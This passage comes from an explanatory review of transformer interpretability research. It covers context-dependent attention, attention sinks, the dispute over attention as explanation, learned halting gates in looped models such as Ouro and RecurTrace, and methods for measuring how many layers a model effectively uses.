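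Each g starts at 0.5 and changes as the classifier trains. A low g means the head's average pattern works about as well for the task as its normal one. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, replacing heads in order from lowest g to highest hurt performance less than replacing them in random order or layer by layer. Starting with the highest g hurt performance most.

Learned spans and g are both single numbers per head that stay fixed after training, but only g measures how much the task benefits from input-dependent attention. If long spans indicated input dependence, heads with long spans should also tend to have a high g. The models in this study had no learned spans to compare.

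### Predicting what a head will do

Adler and colleagues use two kinds of averages by vocabulary. The corpus mean field is the average weight that "was", for example, gives to "October" over all texts where "was" is the current token, counting zero when "October" is absent. The second average, W, includes only those texts that contain "October". If "October" receives a weight of 0.2 when present and appears in one in a hundred of those texts where "was" is the current token, W is 0.2 and the corpus mean field is 0.002.

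To predict what a head will do in a particular text, they take W for each token in the text and rescale the results to sum to one:

predicted weight on token t = W(t) ÷ (sum of W over all tokens in the text)

The predicted output, called the context mean field, is the sum of the tokens' usual values, each multiplied by that token's predicted weight. It ignores word order.

In the "Maria lost her keys" example, suppose that W is 0.08 for "Maria" and 0.06 for each of the other two words. The predicted weights are then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose also that the value of "Maria" is usually 7, but is 10 here because lower layers have added information from the surrounding text. The predicted output is 3.4 and the actual output is 7.45. The gap of 4.05 splits exactly into two parts:

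- **Unusual routing:** sum of (actual weight − predicted weight) · actual value = 2.85
- **Contextualized values:** sum of predicted weight · (actual value − usual value) = 1.20

Real outputs are vectors, so Adler and colleagues measure the mean-field deviation as one minus the cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted outputs. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The measure ignores length, so an output that points in the predicted direction but is twice as long as predicted has a deviation of 0.

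### When attention starts to depend on context

Adler and colleagues used the context mean field to replace attention in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. For each model, they tested 19 of the copies that Pythia's developers released from throughout training. They replaced the output of every head at the 1,000 most common tokens, which cover 65 percent of positions in the text.

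Up to about training step 100, the replacement changed the prediction error by only a few thousandths of a nat (the unit of error when using natural logarithms), while the models' error fell by more than three nats through training. From about step 128, the replacement began to increase the error more, and its effect grew sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. The change came at the same point in all three models.

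At the start of training, a Pythia head's attention to different tokens varied by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with more than 20 by the end. Early in training, a head could therefore attend to the whole context while its attention pattern hardly depended on the text.

By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with mean-field attention all three had similar errors. The larger models' advantage therefore came from context-dependent processing, which fits the earlier finding that stronger models lose more performance when their attention is constant.

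After the induction heads formed, the deviation levelled off in the smallest model and fell in the other two, while the damage from replacing attention continued to grow. So a head's output can move closer to its average even as the model depends more on the remaining difference.

The researchers also compared prompts that rely on context to different degrees. The induction prompts repeat part of a random sequence, and the few-shot prompts give five examples of a task, such as "hot:cold", followed by a new case. In the random prompts, nothing in the context helps predict the next token. The table shows the results for GPT-2, with added error in nats.

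| Prompt | Deviation | From routing | From values | Added error with mean-field attention | Added error with shuffled context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 | 7.09 |
| Few-shot | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 | 5.86 |
| Ordinary text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| Random tokens | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 | 0.20 |

Deviation was highest where the answer depended most on the prompt, and the order was the same in Gemma-2-2B. But in GPT-2, deviation was the same for ordinary text and random tokens, even though mean-field attention made predictions much worse on ordinary text and slightly better on random tokens. Random sequences are very different from the texts used to compute the averages, so a head's attention to them is unusual without being useful. Deviation can show that a head is responding to the specific input, but we have to replace its attention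 with the average to see whether that response helps the model.

### Predictable heads that still matter

Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by deviation, this time averaging each head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction. Three induction heads were in the top 20. Several heads that always attend to the previous token ranked near the bottom, although earlier research had found that such heads supply information that induction heads need.

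Suppose a text mentions "Maria Lopez" and later repeats "Maria". At "Lopez", a previous-token head adds a trace of "Maria" to the token's vector. At the second "Maria", an induction head uses that trace to locate "Lopez" and helps the model predict it. The previous-token head does the same thing at every position, which makes it predictable, but the induction head could not locate the right token without it. Adler and colleagues suggest that retrieval from context may generally need a uniform first step and a variable second one. They did not test this by removing the predictable heads, so the evidence that those heads matter comes from the earlier research.

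Averaging also affects the ranking, because the mean field predicts a previous-token head poorly in any single text, but these errors largely cancel over many texts. The head's low rank means that its average behaviour is predictable from vocabulary, but it may still have a substantial effect on individual inputs.

Two heads with almost the same reach can be at opposite ends of the ranking by deviation from average. A previous-token head ranks low and needs a range of only one token, but the head with the second-highest deviation in GPT-2 also usually attends to the token just before the current one. It passes on information about that token's place in the text, which can't be predicted from vocabulary alone. The previous-token and induction heads do fit the idea that longer spans go with more input dependence, since an induction head may have to attend hundreds of tokens back and deviates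 more from its average.

### Attention that carries no content

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, the study of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads described earlier, found that about 60 percent of all attention weight fell on attention sinks, and 84 percent in one early layer. Half of the heads put at least 90 percent of their weight on sinks for at least 3.8 percent of tokens, and a quarter of the heads did so for at least 22.6 percent.

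In two of the layers, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the latest 64 tokens increased the model's error more than setting the head's whole output to zero. Moving the weight from a harmless sink to real content adds noise.

A learned span could be long simply because the head needs an attention sink. If the only available sink is the first token of the text, shortening the span would remove it and shift attention weight onto nearby words. A long span would then improve task performance even if the head never used any distant content. Xiao and colleagues, and Donhauser and colleagues, avoided this problem by keeping the first tokens available to heads that they otherwise restricted to recent text.

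Some distant attention outside the sinks also seems to carry little content. In Mistral-7B, commas, articles and other function tokens at least 65 positions back received 17.3 percent of the non-sink attention weight, almost as much as distant content words. The study then tested whether attention to distant tokens helps predict the model's next token, using a rule that copied whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When attention from the 16 heads that were best at reading distant content determined which occurrence to copy from, the rule improved a simple predictor's agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. With the 16 heads that attended most to distant function tokens, the gain was at most 0.14 points, smaller than the gain from rules that used no attention.

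### Changing the prompt and limiting the window

Another intervention changes the input and limits how far the change can spread. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny random changes to the vectors of a prompt and had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer it. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any difference between two answers came from the changes to the prompt. The researchers limited attention to a window of w tokens and counted how many tokens the model wrote before the answers first differed.

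With a window of one, each token attended only to itself and the answers never diverged. With very small windows they diverged almost at once, because the first new tokens depended mainly on the few altered tokens just before them. With intermediate windows the answers never diverged during the test, because the larger shared context weakened the effect of the changes on the first few tokens, and the altered prompt then fell outside the window before it could change any later ones. With large windows the prompt stayed in range, and the answers diverged after a delay.

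The results support a limited version of Bhargava's proposal, in which a head's span caps how sensitive it can be to distant text. But sensitivity below that cap doesn't simply rise with the span, since the model was more sensitive with a very small window than with an intermediate one.

The ceiling is strict only for a single layer. Tokens generated while the prompt was in range may carry faint traces of the changes, and later tokens can attend to those tokens. In the intermediate case, the answers stayed the same because any traces were too weak to change which tokens the model chose, though the internal vectors may have differed. The researchers also set one window for the whole model after training, so the experiment does not show how a model with a separate learned span for each head would behave.

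### A long span with little response, and a short span with a strong one

When the input to a head changes slightly, its output can change in two ways. The attention weights may shift, or the values may change while the weights stay the same. Jaca and colleagues separate the two as

change in output = (change in weights) · values + weights · (change in values)

A change in the input can change a head's output through the attention weights and through the values. If the weights stay fixed, the head only averages the changes in the values, so it cannot make them larger. Changes in the weights can amplify a small change in the input if they move a lot of weight between tokens with very different values. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026), a study of forecasting models, derives a similar split and notes that freezing the attention weights leaves out the part that comes from their dependence on the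 input.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues found a head, which they call Head B, that spreads its weight evenly over the whole range. In an idealized version with 1,000 tokens in range, each token has a weight of 0.001 on every input. Replacing these weights with their average across inputs changes nothing, and changing one token's value barely affects the output. Training could still give this head a long span, because an average over 1,000 characters may indicate a text's language or topic better than an average over 50. The output would change if the whole text switched from English to French, but hardly at all if a single word changed.

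Now imagine a head that can attend only to the two previous tokens, whose values are 10 and −10. A feature u of the current token decides between them. The two scores differ by 10u, so the softmax gives an output of

10 · tanh(5u)

The output is almost exactly 10 when u is 1 and almost exactly −10 when u is −1. If both cases are equally common, the average attention is half on each token, and fixing attention at that average makes the output 0 every time. The output then carries no information about u, even though the head's span is only two tokens.

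The head's sensitivity to small changes also varies with the input, even when its span and other settings stay the same. Near u = 0, a change of 0.01 in u moves the output by about 0.5. Near u = 1, the same change moves it by less than 0.0001, because nearly all the weight is already on one token. A head can therefore depend strongly on its input and still have very low sensitivity to small changes.

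These heads are invented, so they show only that a span need not match either property. Span could still be related to these properties in trained models. Li, Tai and colleagues found that the least variable heads attend less to nearby text, which suggests that heads like the first one may be fairly common.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

A similar question about attention weights led to a well-known dispute in 2019. Researchers often highlighted the words with the most attention and presented them as the reason for a model's answer. Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) tested this practice mainly on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The networks classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another.

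They first checked whether attention agreed with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changed when they removed the word, and the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in the word's vector. In a recurrent network classifying movie reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with the effect of removing words, where 1 means perfect agreement. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words before applying attention, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.65. The recurrent network's vector for one word can include information from all the others, so a high weight on "waste" need not mean that this word decided the answer. The same applies to the upper layers of a transformer.

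Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models and found that shuffling them often made little difference to the output. They could also frequently find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was". They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the same prediction. Changing the attention did change the output in some cases, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

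*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the correlation results but disputes the conclusions drawn from the altered attention weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without showing that any model would produce them. Finding another set of weights also doesn't make the original explanation false, because a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

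Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed learned attention weights. On news classification, equal weights over all words scored 0.960 and learned weights scored 0.964, so this task can show little about the value of attention as an explanation. The difference was larger on movie reviews, where equal weights scored 0.879 and learned weights scored 0.902.

They then trained whole models to give the same answers as the originals with different attention. This worked, but the alternatives were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. They compared the two sets of weights by using each to guide a simple model that looked at every word separately. On movie reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with even weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original attention had therefore picked out words that were also useful to a different model.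 *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, a 2022 follow-up, reports that the same approach failed to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which suggests that such alternatives are harder to find on some tasks.

The dispute depends partly on what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention may give a plausible explanation of an answer without faithfully showing how the model reached it. Bhargava's proposal requires a faithful explanation, because it concerns how a layer responds to its input.

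A learned span is less direct evidence than an attention weight that a word affected the answer, because the span only allows the head to give that word weight. If a large weight does not establish the effect, the span cannot either.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is also relevant to spans. A model's learned spans can still be meaningful even if a different penalty or starting value can produce different ones, because the model learned its other weights alongside them. They may accurately describe how that model works without showing what the task requires of every model.

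A counterpart to their test with even weights is to check whether a model needs learned spans at all. Learned spans helped in the text models of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, but Bhargava's scores don't indicate that the questions about pictures required them. Repeated runs from different starting weights would also show how much the spans vary by chance.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared learned spans with input dependence or sensitivity head by head. One could hold each head's attention constant in turn in a model with learned spans, and check whether performance drops most for the heads with the longest spans.

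Comparing spans with sensitivity would be harder because the result could depend on how sensitivity is measured. The usual starting point is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) shows that average attention can approximate the Jacobian of a single layer, but only by ignoring how the attention weights depend on the input. This approximation would leave out most of the two-token head's response.

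*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) focuses on the part that this approximation ignores. It scores each head by the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which adds up how strongly each attention weight responds to a change in its own score. The trace equals 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. Another common measure is the spectral norm, which is the largest response to a change of fixed size in the scores. The two can rank the same heads in opposite orders:

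| Attention pattern | Trace | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Even over 1,000 tokens | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Even over 2 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All on one token | 0 | 0 |

The head with the longer reach is more sensitive when measured by the trace but far less sensitive when measured by the spectral norm. Both measures also start from the scores rather than from the head's input, so they would give the idealized Head B the values in the top row even though its scores never change with the text. A fair comparison would have to measure how the head's output responds to its input.

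## Models that learn when to stop computing

Depth has an advantage over a static span as evidence, because several kinds of model compute it afresh for each input. Researchers can also rerun the same input with more or fewer loops to see whether the answer improves. (LayerDrop, whose depth is fixed, doesn't allow comparisons between inputs.)

### From penalties to quotas

In 2016, Alex Graves proposed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) for recurrent networks. An ACT network can take several computing steps on each item in a sequence, and it moves on once a running total of stopping probabilities is high enough. Training penalizes extra steps, much as a span penalty discourages attending to extra positions. The Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies one block of layers repeatedly and can use ACT to vary the number of repetitions for each token.

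PonderNet (2021) sets one depth for the whole input. It replaces ACT's penalty on extra steps with a prior, a designer-chosen target distribution over stopping points. The prior is geometric, so it gives each stopping point a lower probability than the one before. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RecurTrace* that both ACT's penalty and PonderNet's prior reward early stopping.

*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) limits how many tokens each layer can process. A small trained router scores the tokens, and only the top k go through the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. The total computation is therefore known in advance, but which tokens receive it depends on the text.

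*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets a quota for the share of tokens that go through each loop. With a maximum of three loops, all tokens go through the first, two-thirds go through the second and one-third go through the third. The average is therefore always two loops per token, however easy or hard the text is.

Under a quota, a token's depth depends on how its router score ranks against the other tokens' scores. If six tokens in a nine-token passage go on to the second loop, a token with a score of 0.6 continues when it ranks among the top six, but a token with the same score stops after one loop when seven others score higher. During training, the ranking also includes later tokens, which don't exist yet when the model is writing text, so Bae and colleagues need an extra router or training term to predict which tokens would have continued.

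In another version, the router sets each token's depth at the start from that token's vector. This removes the direct competition between tokens, but a balancing term in the training loss typically pushes the model to use the three depths about equally often, so other tokens still influence a token's depth through training.

Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, has a halting gate that sets the number of loops for each token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, first trained it with eight loops, but training was unstable, so they reduced the maximum to four. The gate therefore cannot assign a token more than four loops, however hard the token is to predict.

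### The halting distribution

After each loop t, Ouro's gate computes a probability e_t of stopping there, given that the token has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is

q_t = e_t · (1 − e_1) · (1 − e_2) · … · (1 − e_{t−1})

The last loop gets all the remaining probability, so the q values sum to one. With three loops and a stop probability of one half after each of the first two, the distribution is as follows:

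| Loop | Chance of reaching it | Stop probability | q | Running total of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 (last loop) | 0.25 | 1 |

The expected depth is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 loops. In use, the model follows a fixed rule and stops at the first loop where the running total reaches a threshold set by the designer. A threshold of 0.4 would stop this token at loop 1, a threshold of 0.7 at loop 2, and a threshold of 0.8 at loop 3.

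Training uses the same distribution in its loss:

loss = average of [sum over loops of q_t · ℓ_t + β · KL(q ‖ π)]

Here ℓ_t is the prediction error if the model stops at loop t, and π is the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from π and is zero when they match. The designer chooses its weight, β. For the distribution in the table, the penalty is zero if the prior is also 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and 0.059 · β if the prior gives each loop a probability of one third. Unlike a span penalty, which always favours shorter spans, a prior can favour shallow depths, deep ones or an even spread.

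The q values therefore determine both where the model stops and how much each loop's error counts in training. If e_1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the weights become 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The weight on loop 3's error falls from 0.25 to 0.05, so training does little to improve the model's answers there. A low depth could then mean that the input is easy, or that the model never learned to do anything useful with a third loop.

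The same feedback can favour deep loops. Zhu and colleagues explain that later loops usually have lower errors at first, so the gate gives them more weight. Those loops then receive more training and improve further, until every token uses the maximum number of loops. They chose a uniform prior over the loops to prevent this without favouring any depth.

### Separating the stopping rule from the training weights

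Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested what happens when the gate no longer controls the training weights. In their main task, modular arithmetic, a small looped transformer computed expressions with up to 10 operations and gave the remainder after dividing by 23. The model could apply its four layers up to six times. The number of operations measured difficulty independently of the model.

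Some of the models had a gate that was trained with the rest of the model. The others had no gate, and each loop's error had a fixed weight, the same for every expression. One set of weights was uniform, and another was geometric, falling from 0.30 at the first loop to 0.07 at the fifth, with the remaining 0.17 on the sixth. A simple confidence rule, added after training, stopped the models without gates once the top answer's score was far enough above the second's.

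The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach each level of accuracy, over three training runs. For the models with gates, the researchers used whichever β worked best.

| Training weights | Stopping rule | 95% correct | 98% correct | 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, geometric | Confidence | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate, geometric prior | Gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
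| Two-layer gate, geometric prior | Gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Fixed, uniform | Confidence | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| Linear gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |

Most of the saving came from varying the depth between expressions. With the geometric weights, the model needed an average of 3.5 loops to reach 99 percent when it used the same number for every expression, compared with about 1.5 under the confidence rule.

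The learned gates responded to difficulty, giving harder expressions a higher probability of stopping late. But late stopping helps only if the later answers are good, so Popescu and colleagues ignored the stopping rules and read off each model's answer after every loop. The models with fixed weights gave useful answers in the early loops, even for hard expressions, while the models with gates were often less accurate early on. In one comparison, a gated model got 76.1 percent right after all six loops, against 100 percent for a model with fixed weights, and changing the stopping threshold could not have made up that difference.

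They then tested whether the gate itself was at fault by freezing trained models and training new gates on their internal states. On a model trained with fixed weights, the new gates came close to full accuracy with far fewer loops, so even a simple gate can learn a good stopping rule. On a model trained with a gate, the new gates did about as well as the old one. The problem was therefore mainly in the states the loops produced, which the original gate had helped shape through the training weights.

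This makes the depths from a jointly trained gate hard to interpret. The model may stop late on an expression because the expression requires many steps, or because the gate gave the early loops too little weight for them to learn to solve it. In modular arithmetic, the number of operations can distinguish these explanations, but ordinary text has no comparable independent measure of how many steps it requires.

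The evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks. Fixed weights had a smaller advantage on the second task, determining whether a string of up to 40 bits contains an odd number of ones. With uniform weights or a uniform prior, all three kinds of model got 99.6 percent right. The model with fixed weights used 1.30 loops on average, compared with 1.77 for the linear gate and 2.37 for the two-layer gate.

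### Ouro's gate

Ouro's developers partly separated the two functions themselves. After training the gate and model together, they froze the model and trained only the gate, using the improvement from each extra loop as the signal. If a loop reduces a token's error by I, the target probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

The target is 0.99 for an improvement of 0.1 and 0.44 for no improvement, so a token that has stopped benefiting gives only a mild push towards stopping.

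On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Zhu and colleagues found that the gate with this extra training scored about 66 percent with an average of 2.5 loops, and the gate without it about 64 percent. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 percent with two loops for every token and 66.7 percent with three. A simple rule that ended the loops when a token's vector had almost stopped changing came within 1 or 2 points of the better gate.

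Popescu and colleagues compared the released gates with a wider set of simple rules on six benchmarks, using both sizes of Ouro. They did not retrain the models, so the comparison tests only the stopping rule. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, the smaller model scored 72.9 percent in 3.13 loops with a simple rule and 72.8 percent in 3.94 loops with the gate. The gate did better elsewhere, including on MMLU with the smaller model. The results show no consistent advantage for the gate, but many of the differences are small and come from single runs, so they don't establish that the simple rules are better.

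The average depths in this comparison also don't rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The larger model used 3.68 loops on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and got 87.2 percent right. On the harder ARC-Challenge, it used 3.38 loops and got 66.6 percent. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, so the gate could have rated ARC-Challenge as harder and still stopped earlier on it.

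In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) looked at the loop at which each token stopped in Ouro. Almost all tokens stopped at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and none stopped at loop 1. Most also stopped at the same loop as the token before them. Mishra and colleagues conclude that Ouro behaves roughly like a model with a fixed, lower depth.

They attribute this to the prior, which training applies to each token separately. Suppose four tokens each have an obvious best depth, one at each of the four loops. A gate that assigned each token to its best loop with certainty would incur the largest possible penalty on all four, because each token's distribution would be as far as possible from uniform. The penalty is smallest when every token has the same uniform distribution, regardless of difficulty.

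An even distribution over the four loops would also produce much the same pattern of stops. Its running totals are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so a threshold of 0.3 stops every token at loop 2, and a threshold of 0.6 stops every token at loop 3. Ouro's gate is not quite this uniform, but a gate that ignored the text could produce a similar pattern.

The proposed remedy applies the prior to the average distribution over a whole training batch. The four tokens in the example then incur no penalty, because their average is even. Mishra and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models both ways, and depth varied much more from token to token with the batch average. In the few samples they inspected, the tokens that stopped early were easy ones such as commas and spaces. However, the batch average brings back a loose quota, because a token can stop early during training with little penalty only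 if others stop late.

Even in the original Ouro models, the small differences in depth seem to matter. Ouro's own code computes all four loops for every token, because later tokens may need its keys and values from each loop. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens reuse the keys and values from the last loop a token completed, so that computation could stop early. On six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, the larger reasoning model scored 48.9 percent with two loops for every token and 61.8 percent with three. With an average of 2.30 loops, it scored 58.5 percent. Linear interpolation between the first two scores would give about 53 percent, so the gate probably gave the extra loops to tokens that benefited more than most. Giving them to randomly chosen tokens would test this directly.

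### A gate trained after the loop

Wang and colleagues got better results from a learned gate. Their system, RecurTrace, starts with an existing language model, Qwen3, and repeats three of its middle layers. An added memory lets each token use its own states from earlier loops. The gate averages the model's states over the prompt and sets a single depth that the model uses for every token of its answer.

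To train the gate, they first recorded the error on each training example at every depth from 1 to 16. The gate learned to predict whether any deeper loop would reduce the error by more than 0.01. They froze the rest of the model at this stage, so training the gate could not change how the loops worked.

The main test used the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2,400 questions from MathQA, a set of math word problems. The results are averages over three training runs.

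| Stopping rule | Average loops | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One loop for every question | 1 | 50.0% |
| Two loops for every question | 2 | 54.7% |
| Eight loops for every question | 8 | 53.6% |
| Sixteen loops for every question | 16 | 47.5% |
| Gate trained with ACT's penalty or PonderNet's prior | 1 | 50.0% |
| Confidence rule | 5.63 | 54.1% |
| Gate trained to continue if the current answer is wrong | 2.12 | 55.7% |
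| RecurTrace | 2.04 | 56.9% |

RecurTrace beat the best fixed depth by 2.2 points with almost the same computation. It ran at least two loops on every question, a minimum chosen on separate data, and stopped there on 97.3 percent of them. On the roughly 65 questions that went further, 56 answers changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, which accounts for the entire gain over two loops.

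Wang and colleagues call a question hard if the model gets it wrong after one loop. At this setting, the gate gave hard questions only 0.06 more loops than easy ones on average. When they lowered the threshold and removed the two-loop minimum, hard questions got 3.10 loops and easy ones 2.50, but accuracy fell to 53.6 percent, lower than when every question got two loops.

A learned depth of this kind also estimates how much further computation will help, rather than how difficult a question is, so a very hard question can have the same depth as a very easy one. Of the 1,087 questions that the model got wrong with two loops, it answered only 151 correctly at any depth up to 16. The other 936 were hard, but more loops did not help, so a good gate should stop early on most of them. This may be why the gate trained on wrong answers did worse than RecurTrace, since it was trained to use more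 loops on these questions too.

### Why both results can hold

Popescu and colleagues found problems with gates trained together with the model, but Wang and colleagues trained RecurTrace's gate afterwards. They drew the number of loops at random while training the repeated layers, and measured the error at that depth. About 10 percent of training passes used one loop, 19 percent used two, 20 percent used three, and the rest used four to eight. Because the draw doesn't depend on the input, its average effect is the same as giving each loop's error a fixed weight. RecurTrace is therefore close to the fixed-weight models of Popescu and colleagues with a gate added later, which also worked well in their frozen-model test.

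The studies differ more on confidence rules, which did very well on modular arithmetic and poorly on MathQA. The tasks probably explain the difference. The arithmetic model eventually solves nearly every expression, so low confidence usually means that another loop will help. On MathQA, the model's confidence can stay low on a question it will never answer correctly, so a confidence rule keeps it looping without benefit.

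PonderNet-style training also worked on the frozen arithmetic models, but on MathQA it stopped every question after one loop. Wang and colleagues think the pressure to stop early outweighed the benefit of extra loops because so few questions benefit from them. Weakening that pressure tenfold made no difference. They don't take this as evidence against ACT or PonderNet in systems that train the gate and model together, which is the setting those methods were designed for.

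### Reading a learned depth

Unlike a static span, a learned depth can show whether the model used more computation on one question than on another. A halting gate also uses better information than a dynamic span, because its input is the state produced by the completed loops.

However, the number depends heavily on the threshold. The next table shows how RecurTrace's depths changed with the threshold without a two-loop minimum. The model, gate and questions are the same in every row. The gate's output here is the probability of continuing, so a lower threshold means more loops.

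| Threshold | Average loops | Extra loops on hard questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.24 | 1.82 | 51.1% |
| 0.05 | 4.13 | 1.13 | 53.2% |
| 0.10 | 2.80 | 0.59 | 53.6% |
| 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.29 | 53.3% |
| 0.30 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 51.7% |
| 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 49.9% |

Hard questions received more loops than easy ones at every threshold, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The average depth by itself is weak evidence about MathQA, since the designer could have set it almost anywhere between one loop and nine. The model also had one of its lower scores when the difference between hard and easy questions was largest, because it was running many loops that didn't help.

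Thresholds also complicate the link between depth and sensitivity in the strict sense. In the three-loop example, the running total after loop 2 was 0.75 and the threshold was 0.7. If both stop probabilities fell from 0.5 to 0.45, the total would be 0.6975 and the token would go through a third loop. A small change in the input can thus add a loop, even if that loop leaves the answer unchanged. A different change in the input could alter the model's internal states a great deal without moving the total across the threshold.

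Learned depth also does not identify which layers respond to the input in the way Bhargava hoped learned spans would. In Ouro and RecurTrace, the gate sets the number of loops for a whole block, so every layer in the block runs the same number of times. Mixture-of-Depths selects tokens separately at each layer, but the designer fixes how many each layer processes, such as an eighth of them. Only the choice of tokens can therefore reveal anything about what a layer responds to.

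## Whether ordinary models use more layers on harder inputs

An ordinary transformer has no halting gate, but its effective depth, the number of layers that contribute materially to an answer, can still vary between inputs. Researchers have tested in several ways whether harder inputs use more layers, and their conclusions differ.

### How researchers measure depth use

The simplest measure divides the length of a layer's update, the vector it adds to the residual stream, by the length of the stream. An update of length 2 to a stream of length 10 scores 0.2. The stream usually grows as layers add to it, so an update of the same length scores only 0.05 once the stream reaches length 40. Even a small update can change the answer if two answers are nearly tied.

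The update's direction also matters. An update at right angles to the stream (zero cosine) adds something new, one in the same direction (positive cosine) strengthens what is already there, and one in the opposite direction (negative cosine) erases it.

A more direct test is to skip one layer and measure how much the output or the later layers' updates change. This can overstate the layer's importance, because later layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. It can also understate the layer's importance if another layer does similar work.

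The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped early. It converts the residual stream into next-token scores after earlier layers, whereas a model normally does this only after the last layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that intermediate vectors may not be in the right format for this conversion, and that a readable answer may play no part in the model's computation. A tuned lens reduces the format problem by training a small adjustment for each layer. In one model, it made a computation visible six layers earlier than the logit lens did, according to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026).

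The layer where an answer becomes readable also doesn't show how many steps the model has completed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, inserted intermediate vectors into a second prompt and read the text the model then wrote. On questions that linked four facts, Llama 3-8B's final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first intermediate fact, which became readable at layer 5.6.

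Causal patching tests where a model uses a piece of information. Suppose a story says that Tom is Sam's brother, Leo is Tom's brother and Max is Leo's brother. Max is then Sam's brother, but if Leo is Tom's father instead, Max is Sam's uncle. Researchers run both versions, then rerun the changed one with a single vector, at one token and one layer, restored from the original. They measure how far this brings back the original answer:

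recovery = (gap after patching − gap in changed story) ÷ (gap in original story − gap in changed story)

The gap is the score for "brother" minus the score for "uncle". If it is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed one and 2.5 after patching, the recovery is 0.75.

Restoring the changed word works in early layers, until its information has moved to other tokens. Restoring the final token works only after the information has arrived there. The information moves across the text in the layers in between. Each patch restores only one token, so it can miss information spread over several.

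### Evidence against deeper computation

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B. On ten grade-school math problems, the relative size of the layers' updates dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it and almost none on how the model processed later tokens, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The later layers therefore seem to refine the next token's probabilities without building much on each other's output.

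To compare easy and hard problems, the researchers calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

depth score = sum of (layer number × importance) ÷ sum of importance

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. A layer's importance was how much skipping it changed later layers' processing of future tokens. If three layers have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.7, and if the order is reversed, it is 2.3. The score did not rise with the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset of mathematics problems, or with the number of linked facts in questions from the MQuAKE dataset. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small increase could have been missed.

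The researchers also replaced one token's vector at a time with an average vector to find the layer after which the model no longer needed that token. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the steps in order, tokens for later steps should have stayed important for longer.

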